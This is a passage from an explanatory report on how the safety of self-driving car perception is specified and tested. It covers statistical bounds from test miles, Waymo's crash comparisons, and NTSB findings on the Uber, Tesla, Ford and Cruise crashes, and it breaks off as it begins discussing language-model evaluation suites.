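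Norm balls also give researchers a common way to compare tools. *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications* criticizes them as too restrictive for unseen images but still calls them a fair test bed. Every team in the contest gets the same networks, formulas and time limits, and methods that do better on norm balls can also be used for other properties.

One of the contest's benchmarks comes closer to specifying correctness. A generator network draws a camera image, at most 64 by 64 pixels, of a vehicle at a given distance, and a second network has to report that distance within a small tolerance. As with any property defined through a simulator, a proof covers only the vehicles that the generator can draw. But the property refers to the true distance, so a network that always gave the same answer would fail. In 2026, α,β-CROWN solved 20 of the 21 problems: it proved the property in eight and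 found an image for which the reported distance was too far off in the other 12.

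## What test results and driven miles can prove statistically

A robustness proof covers every image in a norm ball, but most images a car's camera will capture lie outside the balls anyone has checked, so developers rely on test results for those. Statistics determines how far a good result extends to untested images and miles not yet driven. Drawing conclusions about rare, deadly failures requires an enormous number of trials.

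### A perfect score on 10,000 pedestrians

Suppose a detector misses a randomly chosen pedestrian with probability p. The chance that it finds all of n independently chosen pedestrians is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest miss rate that is still compatible with a perfect score at 95% confidence:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If a detector finds all n pedestrians in a test, its miss rate is at most about 3/n, with 95% confidence. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. For 10,000 pedestrians, the limit is about 0.03%, or one in 3,300. The 95% means that a detector with a miss rate above the limit would get a perfect score less than 5% of the time. It is not the probability that this detector's miss rate is below the limit.

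The robotaxi with the low-sun problem was allowed to fail in at most one of 20,000 encounters. To show statistically that it meets this limit, its team would need 60,000 encounters in a row without a failure, which would take 3 billion kilometers of ordinary driving on the figures assumed for that car.

The bound also requires independent trials. Suppose the 10,000 labeled pedestrians come from video and are really 200 people, each visible in 50 frames. If the detector misses someone in one frame, it will probably miss the same person in the next. Survey statisticians use an approximate correction for such clusters:

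effective n = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here m is the number of frames per person, and ρ is the correlation between the results for two frames of the same person.

| ρ | Effective n | Upper limit on the miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 0.03% |
| 0.1 | 1,695 | 0.2% |
| 0.5 | 392 | 0.8% |
| 1 | 200 | 1.5% |

A perfect score gives no information about ρ, the correlation between misses in frames of the same person, because there are no misses to show whether they cluster. The team has to estimate ρ from an earlier detector that did make mistakes, or assume the worst case, ρ = 1, and count people instead of frames. Even a count of 200 people overstates the number of independent samples if they all crossed the same street on the same afternoon.

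The pedestrians must also be a random sample of those the car will meet. Sahu and Carlan (2024), in *Towards Defect-based Testing for Safety-critical ML Components*, warn that results on a test set are hard to extend to the whole operational domain, since the set may be biased or contain too few critical situations. They recommend adding images chosen to expose defects. In their two small case studies, on stop signs and railway tracks, performance fell on the enlarged test sets, as intended. Such images are good for finding weaknesses, but the miss rate on them no longer estimates the miss rate on the road. A team needs separate test sets for finding weaknesses and for estimating the miss rate, and repeated tuning against either one weakens the bound further.

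### Hundreds of millions of miles

The same bound applies to miles. Kalra and Paddock's RAND report *Driving to Safety* uses the 2013 American rate of 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that its cars do no worse, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death, which would take 100 cars 12.5 years of driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so a few million miles without an injury would be enough to show the same for injuries.

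A real fleet will eventually be involved in a fatal crash. The exact Poisson distribution, which describes counts of rare independent events, gives these distances for the same claim:

| Deaths observed | Miles needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 275 million |
| 1 | 435 million |
| 3 | 711 million |
| 10 | 1.56 billion |

Measuring the death rate takes longer than showing that it is below a limit. Kalra and Paddock calculate that estimating a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years with the same 100 cars.

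*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) compares mileage estimates from RAND, Mobileye and Volvo, which range from 5 billion to 30 billion miles depending on how large an improvement over human drivers a company wants to show. It criticizes all three for using the normal distribution, which is inaccurate when there are few crashes. With zero crashes, the usual normal formula gives a margin of error of zero. The criticism doesn't apply to Kalra and Paddock's figure of 275 million miles, which they calculated using the binomial distribution.

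A company can't put a large fleet on the road until it has shown that its cars are safe, and it can't show this by driving until it has a large fleet. In Germany, Walther Wachenfeld and Hermann Winner called this dilemma the "approval trap". *How to Address the Approval Trap for Autonomous Vehicles* (Winner, 2015) uses a Poisson model whose key quantity is the test distance divided by the expected distance between two events.

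Suppose a test fleet drives a distance over which human drivers would average ten fatal crashes. Human drivers would have four or fewer only 2.9% of the time, so the fleet passes at 95% confidence if it has at most four. A fleet that is truly twice as safe would average five and have four or fewer 44% of the time, so it would fail the test more often than not.

At the American death rate, this inconclusive test would take more than 900 million miles. *Clustering-based Criticality Analysis for Testing of Automated Driving Systems* (Schütt, Otten and Sax, 2023) gives 6 billion kilometers as the distance needed for a statistically significant statement about safety. For comparison, Mercedes drove 36 million test kilometers before it released the 2009 E-Class, which had a driver to correct its mistakes.

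RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) warned that it might be impossible to gauge safety accurately until very many autonomous vehicles were on the road. Waymo's experience roughly matched that warning. Its driverless fleet started small, covering 74,000 miles in Phoenix in 2020 and 20.9 million in 2024, and the company had to justify its early releases with other evidence before the statistics were available.

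### What a software update does to the evidence

The bound assumes that the car stays the same. If a company replaces its software after 275 million miles, the new version has driven none of them. If a fleet drives 10 million miles between updates, then even with no deaths, the upper bound on each version's death rate is 30 per 100 million miles, about 28 times the human rate.

Discarding all the miles driven with earlier software would be too strict, because most updates leave most of the car's behavior unchanged. But those miles count for the new version only if there is reason to believe it is no worse than the old one. A company can give a good reason when the update is a small correction to hand-written parking code. Giving one is harder when a network has been retrained, because any of its outputs may have changed.

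Conservative Bayesian inference makes this kind of reasoning explicit. It starts from a limited claim about the failure rate, such as "we are 90% sure that the rate is no higher than ε", and uses the least favorable probability distribution that fits the claim. Ordinary Bayesian inference needs a full distribution over possible failure rates, which nobody can justify in detail. Xingyu Zhao, Lorenzo Strigini and colleagues applied the conservative method to road testing in 2019.

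Let θ be the initial confidence that the rate is at most ε, and let L be the limit the company wants to meet. In the least favorable case, the rate is exactly ε with probability θ, and otherwise just above L. After n miles without a failure, the confidence that the rate is no higher than L is at least

θe^(−εn) / (θe^(−εn) + (1 − θ)e^(−Ln))

Suppose a company starts out 90% sure that its cars' death rate is at most a tenth of the human rate. Under conservative Bayesian inference, it can be 95% sure that the rate is no higher than the human one after 76 million miles without a death. A company that starts out only 50% sure needs 300 million miles, which is more than Kalra and Paddock's 275 million. The method therefore saves miles only for companies that already have strong evidence from design reviews, simulation or earlier versions, and they must state how strong they think that evidence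 is.

The same conservative reasoning applies to updates. If a company is 95% confident in the old version and 90% confident that the update made nothing worse, it can be at least 85% confident in the new version before driving it at all. After five such updates with no new evidence, the guaranteed minimum falls to 45%.

### Estimating what nobody has seen

Developers can also use a fleet's logs to help estimate how much they have yet to encounter. Suppose a fleet has recorded 200 sightings of unusual objects on the road.

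| Type of object | Sightings |
|---|---|
| Cardboard box | 90 |
| Piece of tire | 60 |
| Ladder | 24 |
| Mattress | 12 |
| Wheelbarrow | 6 |
| Eight other types, such as a bathtub and a canoe, once each | 8 |

The Good–Turing estimate, which I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing, is the number of types seen exactly once divided by the number of sightings. Here it is 8/200, so there is about a 4% chance that the next unusual object will be of a new type. This is because if we pick one of the 200 sightings at random and treat it as the last, the chance that its type does not appear among the other 199 is exactly 8 in 200.

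The estimate doesn't identify the new types or their dangers. Like scenario coverage metrics, it also depends on how people define a type. If they group the bathtub and the canoe with the mattress as "large objects", the estimate falls to 3%. It also covers only objects that a person or system detected.

Hauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2019), in *Did We Test All Scenarios for Automated and Autonomous Driving Systems?*, ask how much driving a team must record before it has probably seen every type of scenario. They treat this as the coupon collector's problem, in which someone buys packets until they have every card in a set. With 50 equally common types, a team needs about 225 recorded scenarios on average. If one type makes up only one in 10,000 scenarios, the team needs about 30,000 recordings for a 95% chance of seeing it, which is the 3/n bound solved for n. The rarest type therefore determines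 how many recordings are needed, and since nobody knows how rare an unseen type is, the team has to assume a minimum frequency.

Philip Koopman, a safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, argues in *The Heavy Tail Safety Ceiling* (2018) that very rare kinds of dangerous surprise may together make up much of the risk. In a made-up example, two fleets each meet one dangerous surprise per million miles. The first faces ten kinds of surprise, each occurring once in 10 million miles, while the second faces 10,000 kinds, each occurring once in 10 billion miles. After 100 million miles, both have had about 100 surprises, and their engineers have fixed every kind they saw. The first fleet has almost certainly seen all ten kinds, so none of its risk from them remains. The second has seen only about 100 of its 10,000 kinds, so about 99% of its risk remains.

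The Good–Turing estimate can distinguish these two fleets. Almost no kind of surprise appears only once in the first fleet, while nearly every kind does in the second, which correctly suggests that about 99% of the second fleet's future surprises will be of a new kind.

How much a heavy tail matters depends on how the car responds to unfamiliar objects. If it brakes for anything solid in its path, it can handle a bathtub and a canoe without a separate fix for each. The 3/n bound on the total failure rate also holds regardless of how many kinds of failure there are, as long as the car and its surroundings stay the same. A heavy tail mainly makes it harder for a company to make an unsafe car safe by fixing unexpected failures one at a time.

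### Waymo's 271 million miles

By June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Atlanta, Austin and the San Francisco Bay Area. It compares its crash count with the number of crashes that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas.

| Crashes | Waymo compared with human drivers |
|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 82% fewer (841 fewer) |
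| Serious injury or death | 95% fewer (55 fewer) |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 82% fewer (357 fewer) |
| Pedestrian injured | 93% fewer (87 fewer) |
| Cyclist injured | 86% fewer (56 fewer) |

Waymo counts its crashes, regardless of fault, from the reports that companies must file with NHTSA, the US road safety regulator. The figures for human drivers come from police records and traffic counts, and exclude freeways. Waymo weights them toward the parts of each city where its cars drive most.

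About 32% of injury crashes go unreported to the police, so Waymo raises the injury figure for human drivers to account for them. Without this correction, the reduction would still be about 74%, instead of 82%. Waymo does not apply this correction to the figure for serious injuries.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, used a different method. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read descriptions of crashes from 2021 to 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 crashes that met this standard in about 50 million miles. This rate was 68% lower than that of human drivers, with a 95% confidence interval from 60% to 75%. The rate of injury crashes was 81% lower.

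The institute's analysis still relies on Waymo's mileage and crash reports, and the judgments are subjective, but its agreement with Waymo's result makes a large error in either less likely. The two results differ more in some cities. In San Francisco, Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes, while IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) gives a 35% reduction in crashes that people would report. In Austin, Waymo reports 84% fewer injury crashes, while the institute found a crash rate 4% above that of human drivers, though from a relatively small sample. The two results use different measures and comparison areas. For San Francisco, the institute included Oakland and other surrounding places.

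Teoh and colleagues point out that 31 of the 64 Waymo cars had nobody inside, so there were fewer people to injure. Empty cars can't explain most of the difference, because airbags deploy in them too, and crashes with airbag deployments fell by as much as injury crashes did. A more serious limitation is that the human average includes drunk and distracted drivers, whereas the UN rules require a car to be as safe as a competent and careful driver. Crash statistics can't easily provide that comparison, because nobody records how many miles such drivers drive.

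In the notes to its podcast episode *Autonomously Unsafe?* (2026), the Center for Auto Safety, an American consumer group, accuses Waymo of excluding crashes with pedestrians and cyclists and of relying on outdated configurations. The first charge doesn't fit Waymo's published figures, which include seven crashes that injured pedestrians and nine that injured cyclists. The second has more substance. Waymo pools the miles of all its software versions because dividing them would leave too few for each, so a new version with twice the rate of serious crashes could drive 10 million miles without adding one to the total.

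Schneier, in *AI vs. Human Drivers*, quotes an author who rejects the statistical argument altogether and says that a drug trial with so many deaths would have been halted. But drug trials also depend on statistics, and researchers compare the deaths in a trial with those in a comparison group. The analogy is stronger on consent, because patients agree to take part and pedestrians don't.

### Deaths

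Waymo doesn't report fatal crashes separately, because it considers its mileage too low for a statistically significant result. When the company was providing 50,000 rides a week, Koopman estimated in *Perspective on Waymo's Safety Progress* that it would need perhaps 20 years at that rate without a death to show that it was no worse than the average American driver. Waymo has since grown much faster than Koopman assumed, but its published figures still don't show whether it meets that standard.

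In the areas that Teoh and colleagues studied, human drivers had about 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, or about six over the distance Waymo has driven. Waymo's category of serious injury or death contains about three crashes, compared with an expected 58. If none of the three was fatal, the upper limit on Waymo's fatal crash rate is 1.1 per 100 million miles, half the human rate. If all three were fatal, the limit is 2.9, above the human rate. The calculation is rough because Waymo leaves out crashes for which it couldn't obtain a police report in time.

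Waymo also simulated fatal crashes that human drivers had in Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who caused the crash, and 82% of them when it replaced the other driver. These results are encouraging, but they depend on the simulation.

### From the fleet to the detector

Waymo's record is strong evidence that its fleet injures far fewer people than human drivers do on the same streets. The record covers only those streets, in cities with little snow, and the comparison excludes freeways. California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways in November 2026 after incidents that included an attempt to pass a rolling police roadblock. Teoh and colleagues caution that their results may not apply to new locations or other companies. Other companies don't publish enough mileage data to calculate comparable rates.

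The record also doesn't certify Waymo's perception component. Suppose, as a made-up figure, that a pedestrian gets in the way of a Waymo car once every 10 miles, or 27 million times in all. If perception missed one in 1,000 of these pedestrians, it would have missed 27,000, and even if misses caused all seven crashes that injured pedestrians, only about one miss in 3,900 would have led to an injury. If it missed one in a million, it would have missed 27, and under the same assumption about one miss in four would have led to an injury. The crash count is the same in both cases, although one detector misses 1,000 times as many pedestrians as the other. The worse detector could have a very different record in a faster car, or with different sensors or a different planner.

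## What fatal automated-driving crashes show about unstated perception requirements

An investigation of a single crash can sometimes reveal what a vehicle's detectors miss, which Waymo's crash counts don't. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent US agency, collects a vehicle's logs after selected crashes, questions the developer about the software and publishes its findings with a "probable cause", but it doesn't assign fault or blame. Its reports often show what the perception system output in the last seconds before a crash, and sometimes what the developer had never required it to output.

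The fatal crashes involve two kinds of vehicle. Uber's test car in Tempe had an automated driving system, with an employee at the wheel to supervise it. The Teslas and Fords had driver assistance, which steers and controls speed while the driver must keep watching the road.

### Tempe: a pedestrian pushing a bicycle

On the evening of March 18, 2018, a Volvo SUV with Uber's experimental driving system hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a wide road outside a crosswalk in Tempe, Arizona. The car was inside its operational design domain (ODD) because the road was dry and had street lighting, the car was on a mapped test route, and Uber allowed testing at night and at up to 45 mph.

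The system sorted objects into vehicles, pedestrians, bicyclists and "other". It predicted an object's path from its earlier positions and from a typical goal for its class. Vehicles and bicycles, for example, usually had the goal of following their lane. Objects in the class "other" had no goal, and the system treated them as stationary. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives this sequence from the car's logs:

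| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None; not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane to the left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
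| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The radar first detected the woman from about 107 meters away, and the system tracked an object at her position until the impact but never classified her as a pedestrian. Each time her classification changed, the software stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path. It couldn't calculate a speed from a single position, so it treated her as a new, stationary object even though she had been walking for several seconds. When the classification stayed the same for long enough, the software assumed that she would travel along the lane, as a car or a cyclist would. At 1.5 seconds before impact, the system planned to steer around her to the right, the direction she was walking.

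A person walking beside a bicycle fits two entries on the class list, so some confusion was likely. Even a correct label might not have been enough because, according to the NTSB, the design "did not include consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". The system assigned pedestrians the goal of crossing the road only if they were near a crosswalk. It could still predict a crossing from a pedestrian's measured speed, but only if it continuously classified the person as a pedestrian.

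Uber knew that its test cars would encounter jaywalkers. The cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, and operators told investigators that they routinely encountered people crossing away from crosswalks. The company used motorized dummies to train operators for such encounters. It therefore required its operators to watch for jaywalkers, but its software had no provision for them.

When the system recognized the danger, 1.2 seconds before impact, it began a one-second "action suppression" that Uber had programmed. During this second, the software checked whether the hazard was real and the operator could take over, but the operator got no alert when it began. Uber had added the delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. After the delay, the software would apply its maximum braking only if that could still prevent the collision. It couldn't,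 so the system sounded an alert and began to slow the car gradually. The car hit the woman at 39 mph.

A rough calculation from the logged speeds suggests that the car would have hit the woman even without the suppression. Uber had limited braking to 7 meters per second squared and the rate at which braking could increase to 5 meters per second cubed, so the car needed 1.4 seconds to reach full permitted braking. At 1.2 seconds before impact, it was about 22 meters from her. If it had started braking then, it would still have hit her at 30 mph or more. At 2.6 seconds before impact, when the lidar first classified her as a bicycle, the car was about 50 meters away and could have stopped within 42. A correct prediction of her path at that moment would have been enough to avoid the crash, even with Uber's limits on braking.

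The Volvo had its own automatic emergency braking, which could detect pedestrians. Uber switched it off during automated driving because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes couldn't give priority to one system's commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement, assuming ideal sensors. Its emergency braking avoided the collision in 17 and reduced the impact speed to less than 10 mph in the other three.

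After the crash, Uber changed its software so that it could predict a pedestrian crossing anywhere, kept an object's earlier positions when its classification changed, and braked hard even if this could only soften an impact. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the new version classified the woman correctly 4.5 seconds before the original impact and stopped in time. This shows that the changes fixed this case, but it is weak evidence about how the software would handle the next unforeseen one, because Uber made the changes after studying this crash.

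The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the system. She had been streaming a television show on her phone and had spent 34% of the time in motion looking down. The board listed as contributing causes Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and lack of safeguards against complacency, as well as the pedestrian's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. The board's findings describe the changing classifications as a limitation that Uber should have anticipated and managed, but the probable cause does not include them.

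### Crossing trucks in Florida

On May 7, 2016, near Williston, Florida, a Tesla Model S hit a refrigerated semitrailer turning left across its lanes (NTSB, *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems*). The driver, who was using Tesla's driver assistance system, Autopilot, died. The Center for Auto Safety's *Driver Errors, Overreliance on Automation, Lack of Safeguards* reports the NTSB's finding that the system "was not designed to, and could not, identify the truck".

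The car also had automatic emergency braking, which gave no warning and did not brake, according to Habib's *Investigation PE 16-007*, the record of an NHTSA inquiry. At the time, carmakers designed emergency braking mainly to prevent rear-end collisions. A system can prevent these well if it recognizes the backs of vehicles traveling the same way. The long side of a trailer, with a gap underneath, looks very different. NHTSA closed the inquiry in January 2017 without finding a defect.

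The NTSB found that the probable cause was the truck driver's failure to yield and the car driver's inattention due to overreliance on automation. It added that Tesla's design had let the driver disengage from driving for long periods. According to Goldin's *NTSB Cites Driver Errors, Overreliance on Automation, Lack of Safeguards*, the board also warned that misuse would remain a risk as long as such systems could operate outside the conditions they were designed for. Tesla intended Autopilot for highways without cross traffic, but the software let drivers turn it on elsewhere.

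Nearly three years later, at 6:17 a.m. on March 1, 2019, a Tesla Model 3 in Delray Beach, Florida, had a similar crash. It hit a semitrailer that was crossing a highway from a private driveway, according to the NTSB's *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer*. Investigators found that Autopilot had not consistently detected and tracked the truck, and the car neither warned the driver nor braked. The board again named the truck driver's failure to yield and the car driver's inattention as causes. This time it added two contributing causes, Tesla's failure to restrict Autopilot to suitable roads and NHTSA's failure to verify that carmakers had built in such safeguards.

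The Williston crash might be explained as a situation Tesla had not prepared for. After that crash, a truck crossing in front of a Tesla was a documented hazard. Tesla could have responded by training its system to recognize trailers from the side or by preventing its use on roads with cross traffic. The second option would not have required better perception.

### Lane markings and a barrier in California

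On March 23, 2018, a Tesla Model X was driving on Autopilot in Mountain View, California, in a highway lane next to a left exit. A paved triangle between the lane and the exit ended at a concrete barrier behind a crash cushion. The lane markings led Autopilot to steer into the triangle. No longer following another car, it accelerated from about 62 to 71 mph toward the speed the driver had set. Autopilot gave no warning before the car hit the barrier, and the driver died.

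The NTSB attributed the steering to limitations in the vision software. It also found that Tesla had not designed the collision avoidance system to detect a crash cushion. An earlier crash had damaged the cushion, which made the impact worse.

The triangle has a painted line on each side, much like a lane. A system whose only task is to stay centered between two lines would be doing that task correctly as it drove toward the barrier. A human driver infers from the lines' shape, the barrier and the other traffic that the lines don't enclose a lane, but such a system lacks that information.

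Mountain View is the only one of the four early crashes in which the NTSB included the automation's error in the first part of the probable cause, together with the driver's lack of response. The driver had probably been distracted by a game on his phone. The car left its lane by itself, whereas the cars in Tempe, Williston and Delray Beach failed to react to another road user's movement.

### Ford's BlueCruise and stopped cars

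The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) covers two crashes from early 2024. In both, a Ford Mustang Mach-E using BlueCruise, which lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on certain highways, hit a stationary car at night without braking. The San Antonio crash killed one person and the Philadelphia crash killed two.

In San Antonio, the Ford was traveling at about 75 mph toward a Honda that had stopped in the center lane. The module that should have recorded what the sensors detected saved no data about the crash, possibly because it lost power, so nobody can tell whether the perception system detected the Honda.

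In the Philadelphia crash, which has a better record, the Ford was doing 72 mph in a work zone with a 45 mph limit. Two seconds before impact, its software listed a moving vehicle 71 meters ahead, probably a car swerving around the stopped ones. From 1.6 to 0.6 seconds before impact, it listed no vehicle at all, but an image the front camera saved one second before impact shows the stopped car about 30 meters away, with what looks like a person beside it. At 0.4 seconds before impact, the software listed a stationary vehicle 15 meters ahead with a confidence of 0 on a scale from 0 to 5. Automatic emergency braking required a 5.

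Ford's cruise control also ignored stationary vehicles above 65 mph. Ford defined these as vehicles that the sensors had never registered as moving. It chose this restriction because the software can mistake a distant sign or overpass for a stopped car, and sudden braking for no reason endangers the traffic behind. BlueCruise allowed hands-free driving at up to 80 mph, so between 65 and 80 mph the car controlled its own speed but relied on the driver and the emergency braking to respond to stopped vehicles.

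Ford's requirements for the emergency braking are less clear. According to the owner's manual, it detected stationary vehicles at any speed the car could reach, although darkness and other conditions could reduce its performance. Ford told investigators that it would not expect current systems to identify a stopped car with enough confidence at night and at highway speed. Pedestrian detection worked only up to 50 mph, so it did not cover the person beside the car in Philadelphia either.

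The Mach-E had done well in consumer tests, but at the time these checked automatic braking for a stopped car only up to 25 mph in the United States and 50 mph in Europe. The NTSB concluded that the car's failure at 72 and 75 mph was "not unexpected". The tests had served as an implicit specification that did not cover highway speed.

In this case, a regulator has since written the requirement down. From September 2029, a 2024 federal standard will require most new cars to avoid hitting a stopped car at speeds up to 62 mph, including at night. At speeds up to 90 mph, they must at least brake. The NTSB calculates that a car travelling at 74 mph would hit the obstacle at about 39 mph if it began braking where a car travelling at 62 mph would have to. Like other whole-vehicle requirements, the standard sets no specific requirements for perception.

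The board found that the probable cause in San Antonio was the driver's distraction, probably by the navigation screen, and that the system's inability to detect and respond to the Honda was a contributing cause. In Philadelphia, it found that the probable cause was the driver's impairment by alcohol and distraction, probably by a phone. The contributing causes were her speed and Ford's failure to connect its speed-limiting feature properly with BlueCruise. The board didn't list perception among the causes in Philadelphia, although that crash has the clearest record of a perception failure. According to Shepardson, a Reuters reporter, NHTSA had three pending investigations of BlueCruise and said it would review the NTSB's recommendations.

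### Tesla's cameras in glare and fog

Full Self-Driving (Supervised), Tesla's more advanced driver-assistance system, relies on cameras alone. Tesla added software meant to detect when glare, fog or dust degrades the view and warn the driver. In October 2024 NHTSA began examining crashes in poor visibility, and in March 2026 it moved to an engineering analysis, which often precedes a recall. NHTSA's notice (2026) covers about 3.2 million vehicles and nine crashes, one of which killed a pedestrian, according to Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions*. Investigators were looking at six more incidents, according to FOX 13 Seattle's *NHTSA heightens investigation into Tesla's driver-assistance system*.

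NHTSA suspects that the software failed "to detect a degraded state and to warn the driver appropriately". The suspected defect is a failure to detect that the camera images were no longer good enough, rather than a failure to detect a pedestrian in the glare. An ODD exit is hard to detect with the same sensor that the exit has impaired.

The requirement to notice poor visibility also needs a threshold. Glare across half the sky may leave the road clear, while a small patch can hide a person. To decide when visibility counts as degraded, engineers need to specify what the cameras should be able to see, such as a pedestrian in dark clothes at 60 meters. Tesla has updated the software, but CBT News' *NHTSA escalates Tesla FSD investigation after additional crashes* reports that the update might have prevented only three of the nine crashes.

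### Two comparisons without a driver

A robotaxi has no driver to compensate for a gap in its requirements. On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi operated by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The robotaxi braked but ran over her. Its software then wrongly classified the impact as a side collision. The car pulled over, as Cruise had programmed it to do after minor crashes, and dragged her about 6 meters. She survived with serious injuries. One of the car's side cameras had her legs in view the whole time, but the software did not classify or track them. Cruise recalled 950 cars to change how they behaved after a collision.

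Pulling over is sensible after most collisions, because a car stopped in traffic is a hazard. But it is safe only if nobody is under the car, and the software did not establish this before the car moved.

California banned Waymo from freeways in November 2026 after several of its cars entered a construction closure. Fortune reported that, according to Waymo, no collisions or injuries resulted. The company paused driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year, and by the end of the month it had also issued two safety recalls, one of them still without a fix, according to Carscoops. A car may enter a closed road because it fails to detect the cones, or because it detects every cone but does not conclude that together they close the road. A test that compares detected cones with labeled ones would expose only the first failure.

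### Sorting the failures

These failures fall into four categories: nobody had required perception to recognize the object, the car was outside its ODD, perception did not meet an existing requirement, or perception provided useful information that other software failed to make good use of. Most cases fit more than one category.

| Case | Best fit | Also fits |
|---|---|---|
| Tempe | Information wasted: the software dropped her earlier positions | Requirement unmet: it never classified her as a pedestrian |
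| Williston | Object absent: a trailer seen from the side | Outside the ODD: a road with cross traffic |
| Delray Beach | Outside the ODD: a road with cross traffic | Object absent: a trailer seen from the side |
| Mountain View | Requirement unmet: keeping to the lane | Object absent: the crash cushion |
| Philadelphia | Object absent: stopped cars above 65 mph | Requirement unmet: emergency braking, going by the manual |
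| Tesla in poor visibility | Requirement unmet: noticing a degraded view | Outside the ODD, if the ODD excludes such conditions |
| Cruise | Object absent: a person under the car | Requirement unmet: identifying the type of collision |

San Antonio is left out because there is no record of what the sensors reported. Waymo's construction closure is left out because it could belong in either of two categories, depending on whether the cars detected the cones.

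Whether a crash shows a failure to meet a requirement or a missing requirement often depends on the requirement's wording. If Tesla's system had to "detect vehicles", it failed in Williston. If it only had to "detect vehicles that the car might hit from behind", it met the requirement, and no requirement covered the trailer. ISO 21448 classes both cases as functional insufficiencies.

The category matters more when choosing a repair. Engineers can add a missing object to the labels and retrain the detector, and they can keep a car off unsuitable roads by checking a map. Tempe is the most instructive case because Uber could have prevented the repeated loss of the woman's track without defining a pedestrian. If the software had kept her earlier positions however it classified her, it would probably have predicted that something was moving into the car's lane.

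### Inattentive drivers and hindsight

Investigators have mostly focused on human supervision in these crashes rather than on perception requirements. In each of the fatal crashes that the NTSB investigated, a person was supposed to be watching the road. The board titled its announcement of the Ford findings "NTSB Finds Automation Overreliance Contributed to Two Fatal Ford BlueCruise Crashes". A Ford spokesperson pointed out that the board had found "no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise", KTVZ reports.

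The evidence for this reading is good. In Tempe, an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react. In San Antonio, the road was straight, the Honda was in clear view for about 12 seconds, and a driver ahead of the Ford changed lanes in time to avoid it. The Ford's driver looked at the road for no more than 0.4 seconds in total during the last five seconds before the crash.

Attentive supervision also guards against omissions that nobody has noticed yet, which no list of requirements can do. Programming Uber's software to expect jaywalkers would not have helped with a fallen tree, but a watchful operator could have handled both. Yet about five months before the crash, Uber had reduced the crew of each test car from two people to one. It had no safety division, and its supervisors rarely looked at the videos of the operators. An organization with better safety practices might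 have found the gap in the software, or at least made sure that someone was watching for it.

People are poor at supervising a machine that rarely fails, and the NTSB cites research showing that they miss more failures as the machine gets more reliable. The operator in the Tempe crash had completed the route 73 times in automated mode. A robotaxi without a driver has nobody at the wheel to catch failures.

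Carmakers therefore monitor the driver with a camera, but this perception task has its own specification problem. Ford's system defined distraction as looking away from the road for more than five continuous seconds, and a 0.2-second glance at the road reset the timer. In San Antonio, it rated the driver as attentive throughout the last five seconds. In Philadelphia, the driver was probably using a phone held in front of the windshield. The system registered that she was looking ahead and rated her as attentive with high confidence. Both ratings followed from Ford's definition of attention, which was precise enough to program but did not match what the board and most people mean by watching the road.

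Hindsight is a more serious objection, because a crash makes one missing requirement stand out. Uber's engineers could have listed hundreds of situations their software didn't cover before the crash, but they had no way of knowing which one would kill somebody. Crash reports also can't show how often a design choice prevented harm. Ford's rule about stationary vehicles may have avoided some collisions by preventing false braking. When Uber removed its action suppression, it reported no increase in false alarms, but by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph.

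It is fairer to judge each developer by what it knew beforehand. By that standard, Tesla comes off comparatively well for the Williston crash, since carmakers in 2016 generally didn't expect emergency braking to handle crossing traffic. Uber comes off badly for Tempe, because it was already training its operators to expect jaywalkers. So does Tesla for Delray Beach, which repeated a crash that the NTSB had already investigated. Ford deliberately limited how its cruise control responded to stationary vehicles, so its engineers knew exactly what the system would ignore. The owner's manual warned drivers that cruise control was not a crash avoidance system, but it didn't specify that above 65 mph the car would not slow down for a stopped vehicle.

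## Evaluation suites as implicit specifications of language model behavior

Consumer tests didn't cover the highway speeds at which Ford's emergency braking failed. Developers of large language models, the networks behind chatbots and coding assistants, depend on tests even more than carmakers do. "Give good medical advice" is no easier to turn into a formula than "detect every pedestrian", so model developers use evaluation suites, or benchmarks, which are fixed collections of tasks with scoring rules.

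### How a suite comes to define the behavior

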